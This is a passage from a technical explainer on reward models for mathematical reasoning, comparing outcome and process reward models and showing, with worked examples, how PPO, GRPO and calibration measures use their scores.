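| | After step 1 (0.95) | After step 2 (0.30) |
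|---|---|---|
| Loss with PRM labels (right, wrong) | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Loss with ORM labels (right, right) | 0.05 | 1.20 |

With ORM labels, the loss is large when the model gives the false sentence a low score, so training pushes that score up. This does limited damage because solutions like B are uncommon, and far more examples push the scores of faulty steps down.

Lightman and colleagues left the steps after the first mistake unlabelled to keep the comparison between outcome and process reward models simple. This way, outcome labels and step labels both show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one.

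The two rules also lead to slightly different scores. Under the 2022 rule, the score after step 4 estimates the chance that steps 1 to 4 are all correct. Under Lightman and colleagues' rule, the model is trained on a label for step 4 only if steps 1 to 3 were correct, so its score estimates the chance that step 4 is correct given that the earlier steps are. This difference matters when combining the step scores.

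### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

An ORM's score for a partial solution estimates the chance that the policy will end up with the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier as a value function, the reinforcement learning term for a function that predicts future reward from the current position. The ORM learns this estimate by averaging over the labels of sampled solutions. If 96 sampled solutions to a problem begin with the same step and 30 of them end in the right answer, the label at that step is "right" 30 times and "wrong" 66 times, and the prediction with the lowest loss is 30/96, or about 0.31.

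A PRM estimates whether the steps so far are right, and its score can differ greatly from an ORM's. In the earlier example, one in eight continuations from C's mistaken first step, 2 + 3 = 5, still reached the right answer, so a good ORM would score that step at about 0.125 and a good PRM close to 0. On a hard problem, a correct first step can get a high score from the PRM and a low one from the ORM because the policy rarely reaches the right answer from there.

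A value also depends on the policy. If the policy gets better at catching its own mistakes, the value of C's first step goes up, even though the step is just as wrong. So an ORM trained on an old policy's samples can be out of date for a newer one. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this with automatic step labels, which also measure the chance of success. Best-of-N selection with their reward models helped less when the solutions came from a stronger policy. They suggest that the reward model gave low scores to steps from which the weaker model would have failed but the stronger one could continue.

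*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out that Math-Shepherd's PRM is in effect a value function too. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) deliberately trains a value model to guide a search through partial solutions. It argues that a model built to judge complete solutions might overlook whether an incomplete one is likely to reach a correct answer.

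Reward models trained on preferences don't usually learn a value function, because the standard pairwise loss uses only the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether standard models could identify the better of two responses from the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the pairwise loss, each summed over the tokens of a response:

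- (score at this token − score at the last token)²
- (score at this token − score at the next token)²

The first term trains each intermediate score to predict the final one. The mean of a set of outcomes has the smallest average squared distance from them, so the best intermediate score is the expected final score. The second term keeps the score from fluctuating when a token adds nothing new. For both terms, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one, so that the final score doesn't drift towards the noisy earlier scores.

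With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the first half of a response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on whole responses barely changed (93.5% and 93.6%). The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, improved least. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. These results come from general preference data rather than math, and Nikulkov found that the intermediate scores only approximate the true expected value.

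In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct. The score from a PRM trained on first-mistake labels should instead stay low to the end.

A value function can still help to find mistakes, since a sudden drop in value suggests that something has gone wrong. ProcessBench tests how well a model does this by asking it to name the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), the benchmark computes accuracy separately for solutions with and without an error and reports the harmonic mean, called F1. A model that is right on 90% of the correct solutions and 50% of the faulty ones gets 64, and one that marks every solution as correct gets 0.

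Nikulkov's method averaged 44.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on step labels, averaged 78.3. It is also nine times larger, so the labels don't explain the whole gap. The scores were closer on the GSM8K part, at 68.9 and 87.3.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also gets step scores from outcome labels. It defines the score of a solution as β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model), where β is a constant. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so adding up each token's part of the score through any step gives a score at that step. In Nikulkov's comparison, this method averaged 43.2 on ProcessBench, but in the main experiment its accuracy on whole responses was well below that of a standard reward model.

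### The recipes of 2021 and 2022

Most later work on word problems started from the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues and the two reward models of Uesato and colleagues.

| | Verifier (2021) | ORM (2022) | PRM (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per training problem | 100 | 96 | 3, on hard problems only |
| Label | Final answer | Final answer | First wrong step |
| Starting weights | The fine-tuned generator | The SFT policy | The trained ORM |
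| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Predicts after | Every token | Every step | Every step |

Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier for a single pass over its data. Their default loss was squared error, so a prediction of 0.77 for a correct solution gives a loss of (1 − 0.77)², or about 0.05. Switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. They also kept training the verifier to predict the text of the written solutions, in an equal mix with the scoring task. Because there were 100 samples for each written solution, they repeated the written solutions 100 times to keep the mix equal. Verifiers trained on both tasks did better than verifiers trained only to score.

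Cobbe and colleagues also compared a token-level verifier, which scores a solution after every token, with a solution-level verifier, which scores it once at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly, since it is hard to predict from the first few words whether a solution will be correct, but it ended up better and was still improving late in training. The solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. They suspect that predicting at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising the right answers to the training problems. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed much of the overfitting. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier did about as well as the token-level one.

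Verifiers also did worse than plain fine-tuning when the training set was small, which the team again attributed to memorised answers. With enough data, a large generator paired with a small verifier did better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. This could mean that the verifier often relies on fairly rough cues to recognise bad solutions.

Uesato and colleagues used 10% dropout for the ORM and stopped training early, keeping the version from the first 2,000 steps with the lowest loss on held-out data. They had only 1,560 labelled solutions for the PRM, which is very little for a 70-billion-parameter model, so they started it from the ORM, which had been trained on about 680,000 solutions, and cut the learning rate to a twentieth. Their PRM is therefore an ORM with a small correction from human step labels, so it is not surprising that the two behave alike.

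They added up the scores of all samples with the same final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and then took the highest-scoring sample that reached it. On GSM8K, the SFT policy's final-answer error was 22.3% with a plain majority vote, 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM.

Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM much like the 2021 verifier, but without dropout or the text-prediction task. They trained their PRMs for two passes over the data. They found that a low learning rate was important for stable training, because switching from predicting text to classifying steps is a big change for a language model.

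### Combining the step scores

An ORM's score at the last token serves as the score for the whole solution. A PRM gives one score per step, so someone has to choose how to combine them. Consider three solutions with invented step scores:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps: 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight steps, each 0.95 | 0.66 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
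| Three steps: 0.95, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.40 | **0.97** |

Each rule ranks a different solution first. The product penalises long solutions, even when every step scores well. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step, regardless of length. Using only the last step's score ignores low scores on earlier steps, which is risky if the PRM's scores can recover after a mistake.

The right way to combine step scores into a solution score depends on what the step scores mean. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, their product is the chance that all the steps are right, which is how Lightman and colleagues define the score of a solution. If each score already covers all the steps so far, as under the 2022 labels, the last score should be used, because multiplying would count the same possible errors more than once. For example, scores of 0.9,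 0.8 and 0.7 would then mean a 70% chance that the whole solution is right, but their product is about 50%.

Researchers use all three. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* multiplies the scores, Zhang and colleagues take the lowest, and *FreePRM* (2025) takes the last. For best-of-N, the choice may not matter much. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either good or bad, and all four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 problems, a difference of four problems.

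The choice of how to combine step scores mattered more when *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) used the combined score as the reward in PPO. Of the average, product, maximum and minimum, the maximum gave the best accuracy on GSM8K, while the average and the minimum made the policy worse on both GSM8K and MATH. It is odd that the maximum did best, because it lets one good step make up for any number of bad ones.

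I wouldn't read much into the ranking of the rules, though, because the policy had only 1.3 billion parameters and solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of the problems in the side experiments with the product rule.

### How well reward models rank solutions

An early reward model by Fu and colleagues, trained with the pairwise loss, agreed with annotators on only about 77% of English pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a well-calibrated model would reach that accuracy if its two scores for a pair typically differed by about 1.2.

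Lightman and colleagues tested best-of-N ranking on 500 MATH problems held out of training. For each problem, the reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions from a model based on GPT-4, and a program checked the chosen solution's final answer. The selected answer was correct on 78.2% of the problems with the PRM, 72.4% with the ORM, and 69.6% with a majority vote that used no reward model. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

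However, the two reward models had different training data. The ORM learned from 100 random samples per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, while the PRM's solutions were chosen to be hard to judge. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model saw the same solutions, with labels from the large PRM instead of people. Training on step labels still gave clearly better results. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels from an answer check, probably because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

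The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and math competition exams. It solved 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the calculus questions, the ORM did worse than the majority vote, solving 68.9% compared with 80.0%.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 result on GSM8K, where the ORM and PRM were less than a point apart. Lightman and colleagues had a stronger base model, harder problems and far more human labels, any of which could explain the difference. Later evidence suggests that the choice of problems matters. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs generally beat ORMs, but one of their ORMs was exceptionally strong on GSM8K. A good ORM may be nearly enough for grade-school word problems if the goal is only to pick a correct answer.

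Picking right answers and finding wrong steps are separate skills, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting a step-level measure alongside outcome accuracy. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 87.3 on GSM8K, 80.6 on MATH, and 74.3 and 71.1 on two sets of olympiad-level problems. A strong process reward model therefore misses or misplaces some errors even on grade-school problems.

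### Reward models that write out a check

The reward models above judge a step in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. Since 2025, many researchers have trained PRMs that first write a short check of the step and then give a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these generative PRMs and the two stages "think" and "judge". Training can combine the ordinary text-prediction loss on the written check with a loss on the verdict.

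*ScalePRM* (2025) trains three versions of the reward model. Its ORM outputs yes or no for a whole solution. Its PRM outputs a verdict for each step and then an overall one. Its third model writes a rationale before every verdict. For Solution B, that rationale could include "a day does not contain two days", which gives the model a better basis for rejecting the step than a single pass would.

*GPRM* (2026) checks whether each step is correct in itself, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps use it sensibly. It reads its earlier verdicts when judging each new step. Because GPRM needs the later steps, it can score an unfinished solution only after a model has completed it. This slows searches that build solutions step by step.

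Writing out a check doesn't always give a better reward model. Agrawal and colleagues report these results on PRMBench, where the overall score combines performance on right and wrong steps:

| Model | Writes a check | Right steps approved | Wrong steps caught | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | No | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| PRISM | No | 87.3% | 52.9% | 68.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Yes | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
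| GenPRM-7B | Yes | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |

GenPRM and ThinkPRM, which both write a check, catch many more wrong steps than the original Qwen model, but they also reject more right ones. GenPRM rejects almost half of the right steps. PRISM, the Qwen model retrained with the pairwise loss, writes no check, but it catches slightly more errors than ThinkPRM and approves more right steps. These models are small, and larger ones that write longer checks may well do better.

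Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting right ones. Suppose a share p of the policy's solutions are right, and a reward model that accepts or rejects whole solutions accepts all the right ones and a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α). With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, accuracy can't exceed 83%, however large N is. If the reward model instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some right ones, accuracy still approaches 100% but takes more samples.

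By this argument, GenPRM's strictness would be less harmful than its overall score suggests in best-of-N, where rejecting a solution only means drawing another sample. The proof doesn't cover PPO, where a low score for a correct step makes the policy less likely to write that step again, so rejecting correct steps could do harm.

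## How does PPO use the score?

A reward model scores whole solutions or steps, but the policy writes one token at a time. PPO therefore turns the score into a separate signal for each token and uses those signals to change the policy's weights by a moderate amount. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, the action is the choice of the next token, and the state is the problem plus the text written so far.

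### One iteration

1. The current policy writes solutions to a batch of training problems. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, sampled eight solutions to each of 64 problems, 512 in all.
2. The reward model scores each solution, or each step in it.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty, which grows as the policy becomes more likely to write a solution than the starting model was.
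4. A second network, the value network, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The program compares this prediction with the reward that actually came. The difference is the token's advantage.
5. The program takes several gradient steps on the same samples, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits how far this goes. The value network learns from the same samples.
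6. The program discards the samples, and the updated policy writes new ones.

Sampling is slow, so it helps to train on each set of samples more than once. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,024 solutions at a time and went through them four times in batches of 256, for 16 gradient steps per iteration.

The value network is separate from the reward model. The reward model scores a solution, and its weights normally stay fixed while PPO runs. The value network predicts the reward from an unfinished solution, and PPO keeps retraining it because the expected reward changes as the policy does. The value network usually starts as a copy of the SFT policy or the reward model, with an output layer that produces a single number.

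### The penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues gave each solution this reward:

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy writes the solution, ρ is the probability that the starting model does, and β is the KL coefficient. Suppose Solution A, the correct solution to the Tyrion problem, scores 0.90 and β is 0.1. If the policy is three times as likely to write A as the starting model is, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11 and the reward is 0.79. If the policy is half as likely to write it, the penalty is negative and the reward rises to 0.97.

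Averaged over the solutions the policy writes, ln(π / ρ) is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. PPO therefore tries to maximise

J = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Ziegler and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty that also apply to math. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

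### The advantage of a token

PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

- rₜ is the reward that arrives right after token t. With an ORM it is normally zero until the last token.
- sₜ is the problem plus everything written before token t, and V(sₜ) is the value network's prediction of the total reward from there on.
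- γ (gamma) discounts later rewards. Work on language models usually sets it to 1, so a long solution loses nothing by being long.
- λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much the estimate relies on the value network.

With γ = 1 and λ = 0, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in the value network's prediction from that token to the next. Raising λ to 1 cancels out the intermediate predictions, so the advantage is all the reward from token t onwards minus V(sₜ). A low λ gives steadier estimates but passes on the value network's mistakes. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried λ values from 0.95 to 1 on math problems, and 1 worked best.

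### Clipping

For each token, PPO compares the new probability with the probability at the time of sampling:

ratio = new probability / probability when sampled

The token then contributes the smaller of two products to the objective:

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2.

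The policy gave the multiplication sign in A's first step, 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 0.20 when it wrote the solution. After a few gradient steps the probability is 0.30, so the ratio is 1.5, which clipping cuts to 1.2. If the advantage is 0.5, the token contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 instead of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It would also contribute 0.60 at a probability of 0.24, so raising the probability further doesn't increase its contribution. The probability can still pass 0.24, because all tokens share the same weights and a gradient step for one token changes the probabilities of others.

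Taking the minimum lets PPO correct an update that went the wrong way. If the same token had an advantage of −0.5, the two products would be −0.75 and −0.60. PPO would take −0.75, the unclipped product, so the gradient would still push the token's probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues compared several versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39 because the trained policy did far worse than a random one on one task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. That penalty measured distance from the previous iteration's policy, whereas the one used with reward models measures distance from the starting model.

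Training with a reward model typically needs both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping only limits change relative to the policy at the start of each iteration, so a token whose probability rises 20% per iteration goes from 0.20 to about 0.50 in five iterations. Only the KL penalty penalizes the total drift from the original model.

### One reward at the end or one after every step

An ORM usually gives PPO a single reward at the last token. A PRM can give one at the end of each step, as Wang and colleagues did with their Math-Shepherd reward model.

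This example compares how the two reward models spread credit over Solution A and Solution C, which starts with 2 + 3 = 5 and ends at 10. Suppose half of the policy's first steps are like A's and half are like C's. As in the earlier invented counts, seven in eight continuations from A's first step reach the right answer, and one in eight from C's. Suppose also that both reward models and the value network are perfect, λ is 1 and there is no KL penalty. The PRM follows the 2022 labelling rule, which also counts every step after a mistake as wrong.

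The expected reward at the start is then 0.5 with the ORM and 0.94 with the PRM, which pays for each correct step.

| Step | ORM reward | ORM advantage | PRM reward | PRM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1: 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | +0.50 | 1 | +1.06 |
| A, step 2: 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | +0.13 | 1 | +0.13 |
| C, step 1: 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.94 |
| C, step 2: 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

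With a perfect value network, a single reward at the end is enough to put most of the credit and blame on the first step, where the solutions diverge. The two schemes differ on C's second step, which the ORM penalizes slightly for missing the one-in-eight chance of recovering. If the policy had corrected its mistake there and reached 12, that step would have received +0.88 with the ORM and nothing with this PRM. Training on first-mistake labels therefore does not reward the policy for correcting its mistakes.

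Now suppose the value network has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 everywhere. With the ORM, both of C's steps get −0.50, so the policy learns to avoid 5 × 2 = 10 as strongly as the false start. Step rewards help most with solutions that go wrong late. If the policy writes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 + 2 = 8, the ORM gives −0.50 to both steps, while the PRM gives +0.50 to the first and −0.50 to the second. However, a sum of step scores can also reward the policy for writing more steps.

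### How good are value networks?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the value network of a 7-billion-parameter model during PPO on MATH. To estimate the true value of a step, they had the policy finish the solution from there 256 times and averaged the rewards, each of which was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. The share of correct predictions started low and rose only to about 65%.

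The value network was even worse at comparing steps. Given five candidate next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. The researchers suspect that the network can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, while later steps vary too much. Explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained value network. But a network can score that high by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without identifying which steps mattered.

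VinePPO drops the value network. Instead, the current policy writes nine extra continuations from each step, and their average reward becomes the value of that point. Math-Shepherd labels its training steps in much the same way, but VinePPO draws its continuations from the latest policy, so the estimates don't go out of date. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third with the smaller one. The two methods differed only in how they estimated advantages, so this is good evidence that poor credit assignment was holding PPO back.

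Experiments have given mixed results on whether step rewards help, though they should if value networks are this weak. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO and got 84.1% on GSM8K with step rewards from a PRM, compared with 81.8% with an ORM's single reward. On MATH the figures were 33.0% and 31.3%. Havrilla and colleagues gave PPO an ORM's reward either once or along the way, and it made no difference to final accuracy. One possible explanation for both results is that the gain came from what the PRM had learned, and that delivering an ORM's score more often adds little. Wang and colleagues changed the reward model and the timing together, so their result can't show which change caused the gain.

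### Where the penalised objective leads

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows what a score is worth to the policy. The derivation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) takes a few lines. For one problem, with a sum over all possible solutions y, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Since r(y) equals β × ln(e^(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

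J = β Σ π(y) ln( ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Now let Z be the sum of ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all solutions, and define a new policy π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes its probabilities add up to 1. Putting Z × π*(y) into the formula gives

J = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π = π*. The best policy, π*, gives each solution its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

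*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring solution, even if the reward is perfect. Although a user needs only one good solution to a word problem, a policy that always writes the same one gives PPO nothing to compare, and leaves no other behaviour to fall back on if the reward model is wrong about it. They concede that a case can be made for accepting such a policy in tasks like summarising.

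The formula gives the odds between any two solutions. Z cancels out:

π*(A) / π*(C) = ρ(A) / ρ(C) × e^((r(A) − r(C)) / β)

Suppose A scores 0.8, C scores 0.5 and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of A over C by e^(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20. If the starting model wrote A and C equally often, the best policy writes A about 20 times for every C. If the starting model wrote C four times as often as A, the best policy writes A about 5 times for every C.

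*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies when the reward comes from an answer check. Every solution with the right answer then gets the same factor, so solution B, which reaches 12 by claiming that a day contains two days, keeps its starting odds against A. A learned score that ranks B below A would lower those odds.

### The scale of the reward

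Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL coefficient β, because 2r / β = r / (β/2). A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. To fix that scale, Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model so that its scores on the starting model's samples had mean 0 and variance 1. They used β = 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another. In other runs they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen target.

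Whether PPO uses the raw score or the probability as the reward matters as much as the choice of β. The earlier raw scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for C correspond to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.55. With β = 0.1, using the probabilities multiplies the odds of A over C by about 9, while using the raw scores multiplies them by about 22,000.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy PPO aims for, because the extra factor cancels in Z. Each problem has its own Z, so the constant can differ between problems. PPO can therefore use a pairwise reward model, even though its scores have no natural zero. This applies when each solution gets one score. If each step gets a reward, adding a positive constant to every step's reward would favour solutions with more steps.

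Some PPO implementations make the choice of β nearly independent of the reward scale. Kazemnejad and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and variance 1 and put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Doubling the scores then doesn't change the rescaled advantages, so their balance with the penalty hardly changes.

PPO seldom reaches π*. With a small model and a known reward for positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the best possible reward for a given KL divergence. After 2 million samples, PPO was still well short of it, though more training closed most of the gap. Falling short of π* is probably helpful, because with β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.3 between two solutions would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 400.

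### Making PPO work on word problems

When Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, they saved memory by using one network for both the policy and the value predictions, with a separate branch for the values. The branch had to be fairly large, at four transformer layers. They also had to detach its gradients so that errors in the value predictions updated only the branch, not the shared layers. Otherwise the value and policy updates interfered with each other and training became unstable.

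Havrilla and colleagues found that a KL coefficient of 0.05 was critical. Without it, the policy collapsed after somewhat more than a hundred gradient updates. Earlier work on dialogue had found little need for a penalty, and they attributed the difference to the text, because GSM8K solutions mix broken English with calculator markup and are very unlike the language the model first learned. Kazemnejad and colleagues, however, settled on 0.0001, the smallest of the four coefficients they tried. They used different models and applied the penalty differently, so neither value can safely be assumed to work in another setup.

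The sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are, had to suit the starting model. A temperature of 0.7 worked well when PPO started from an SFT model. When it started from a pretrained model given only two worked examples in its prompt, high temperatures often led to collapse, so the team used 0.2. Higher temperatures give PPO more varied solutions to compare, but they soon make a model without fine-tuning produce nonsense.

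They also tried sampling several solutions per problem and training only on those with the highest rewards, as expert iteration does. Most such settings did worse than using every sample. The best setting sampled four solutions and kept all four, which fits the idea that PPO learns from poor solutions as well as good ones.

### From PPO to GRPO

Much of the work on reasoning has since moved away from PPO. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped ratio and the KL penalty but has no value network. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 in that work, and each solution's advantage is

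A = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the group has four solutions with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the advantages are +0.87, +0.87, −0.17 and −1.57. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage.

Dropping the value network is attractive partly because it saves memory. A value network is typically as large as the policy, and for a 7-billion-parameter model Kazemnejad and colleagues put its memory use at 112 gigabytes, including the optimiser. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the open-source community has largely abandoned value networks since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, multiplies each solution's gradient by its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline. One variant, RLOO,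 uses the average score of the other solutions in the group as that baseline. According to *CATPO* (2026), RLOO and a similar project called Open-Reasoner-Zero showed that these simpler methods can match or beat GRPO.

Direct comparisons don't show that PPO is obsolete. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO and GRPO got nearly equal rewards, 0.567 and 0.575, on a small arithmetic puzzle. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), which trained models to use a search engine, REINFORCE was the most accurate, PPO stayed stable, and GRPO often collapsed.

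Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results after more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A value network makes each update less noisy but adds bias, and larger batches reduce only the noise. PPO should therefore do better than GRPO when batches are small, and GRPO should catch up as they grow. On math problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 256 solutions per update to match a version of PPO that relied lightly on its value network, and about 1,000 to overtake one that relied on it heavily. However, their value network could read the reference answer and a solution, so it was better informed than the ones Kazemnejad and colleagues tested.

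GRPO drops PPO's value network, so only step-level scores from the reward model can tell the good parts of a solution from the bad. DeepSeekMath used a PRM and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, which worked better than one score per solution. The team also retrained the reward model on the new policy's samples, mixed with 10% older data, and made the new policy the reference model for the KL penalty. This improved accuracy further, mostly in the first round. Many later GRPO runs, including those of Wei and colleagues on math, use an answer check instead of a reward model.

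When a learned score is still used, only differences within a group count, and dividing by the standard deviation can greatly enlarge small differences. Suppose four correct solutions score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. An answer check would give all four the same reward, and so an advantage of zero. With the learned scores, the first gets +1.41 and the last −1.41, a wider gap than between the best and worst solutions in the earlier group. Wei and colleagues warn that this division can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially when rewards are continuous. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so those two advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01.

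## Does a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of being right?

A reward model trained with cross-entropy outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can safely be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 90% of the solutions scored near 0.9 are right, about 40% of those scored near 0.4 are right, and so on. Most of the PRMs that researchers have measured are not calibrated, and their scores are usually too high. How much harm this does depends on what the score is used for.

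### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the scores into bins. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of solutions that are right, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (solutions in the bin / all solutions) × |average score − share right|

The table shows ten invented solutions in two bins, with the right ones in bold.

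| Bin | Scores | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | **0.98**, **0.96**, **0.94**, 0.84, 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 5/10 × 0.30 + 5/10 × 0.20 = 0.25, which is poor. The ranking is still perfect, because every right solution scores higher than every wrong one.

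Conversely, a model that gave all ten solutions a score of 0.30 would have an ECE of 0, since 30% of them are right, but it couldn't tell a good solution from a bad one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also depends on how well the scores separate right solutions from wrong ones. It is 0.16 for the model in the table and 0.21 for the constant one, and lower is better. Because a model can have a low ECE without being able to tell solutions apart, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but don't use it to decide which reward is better.

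### Comparing scores across problems

Only differences between a pairwise reward model's scores are meaningful, as Lambert notes, so the zero point can differ from one problem to the next.

Suppose a pairwise model scores the right solution to Tyrion's mask problem 1.2 and the wrong one 0.2. For Natalia's clips, it scores the right solution −0.5 and the wrong one −1.5. Both rankings are correct, and the loss is the same for both pairs. But pooling the four solutions and keeping the top two would select both solutions to the mask problem, including the wrong one. Cross-entropy training penalises scores like these, because the label "right" means the same thing for every problem.

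Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much this matters when a reward model picks the best 30% of responses from many prompts. They trained copies of the same small models on human ratings of helpfulness, with a loss that either included or left out each prompt's true average rating. With 1.7 billion parameters, the version without averages ranked slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses it picked from the whole pool were rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

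Scores from a reward model trained on pairs can still be somewhat comparable across prompts, even though the loss function doesn't require it. The same researchers took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to that prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairs.

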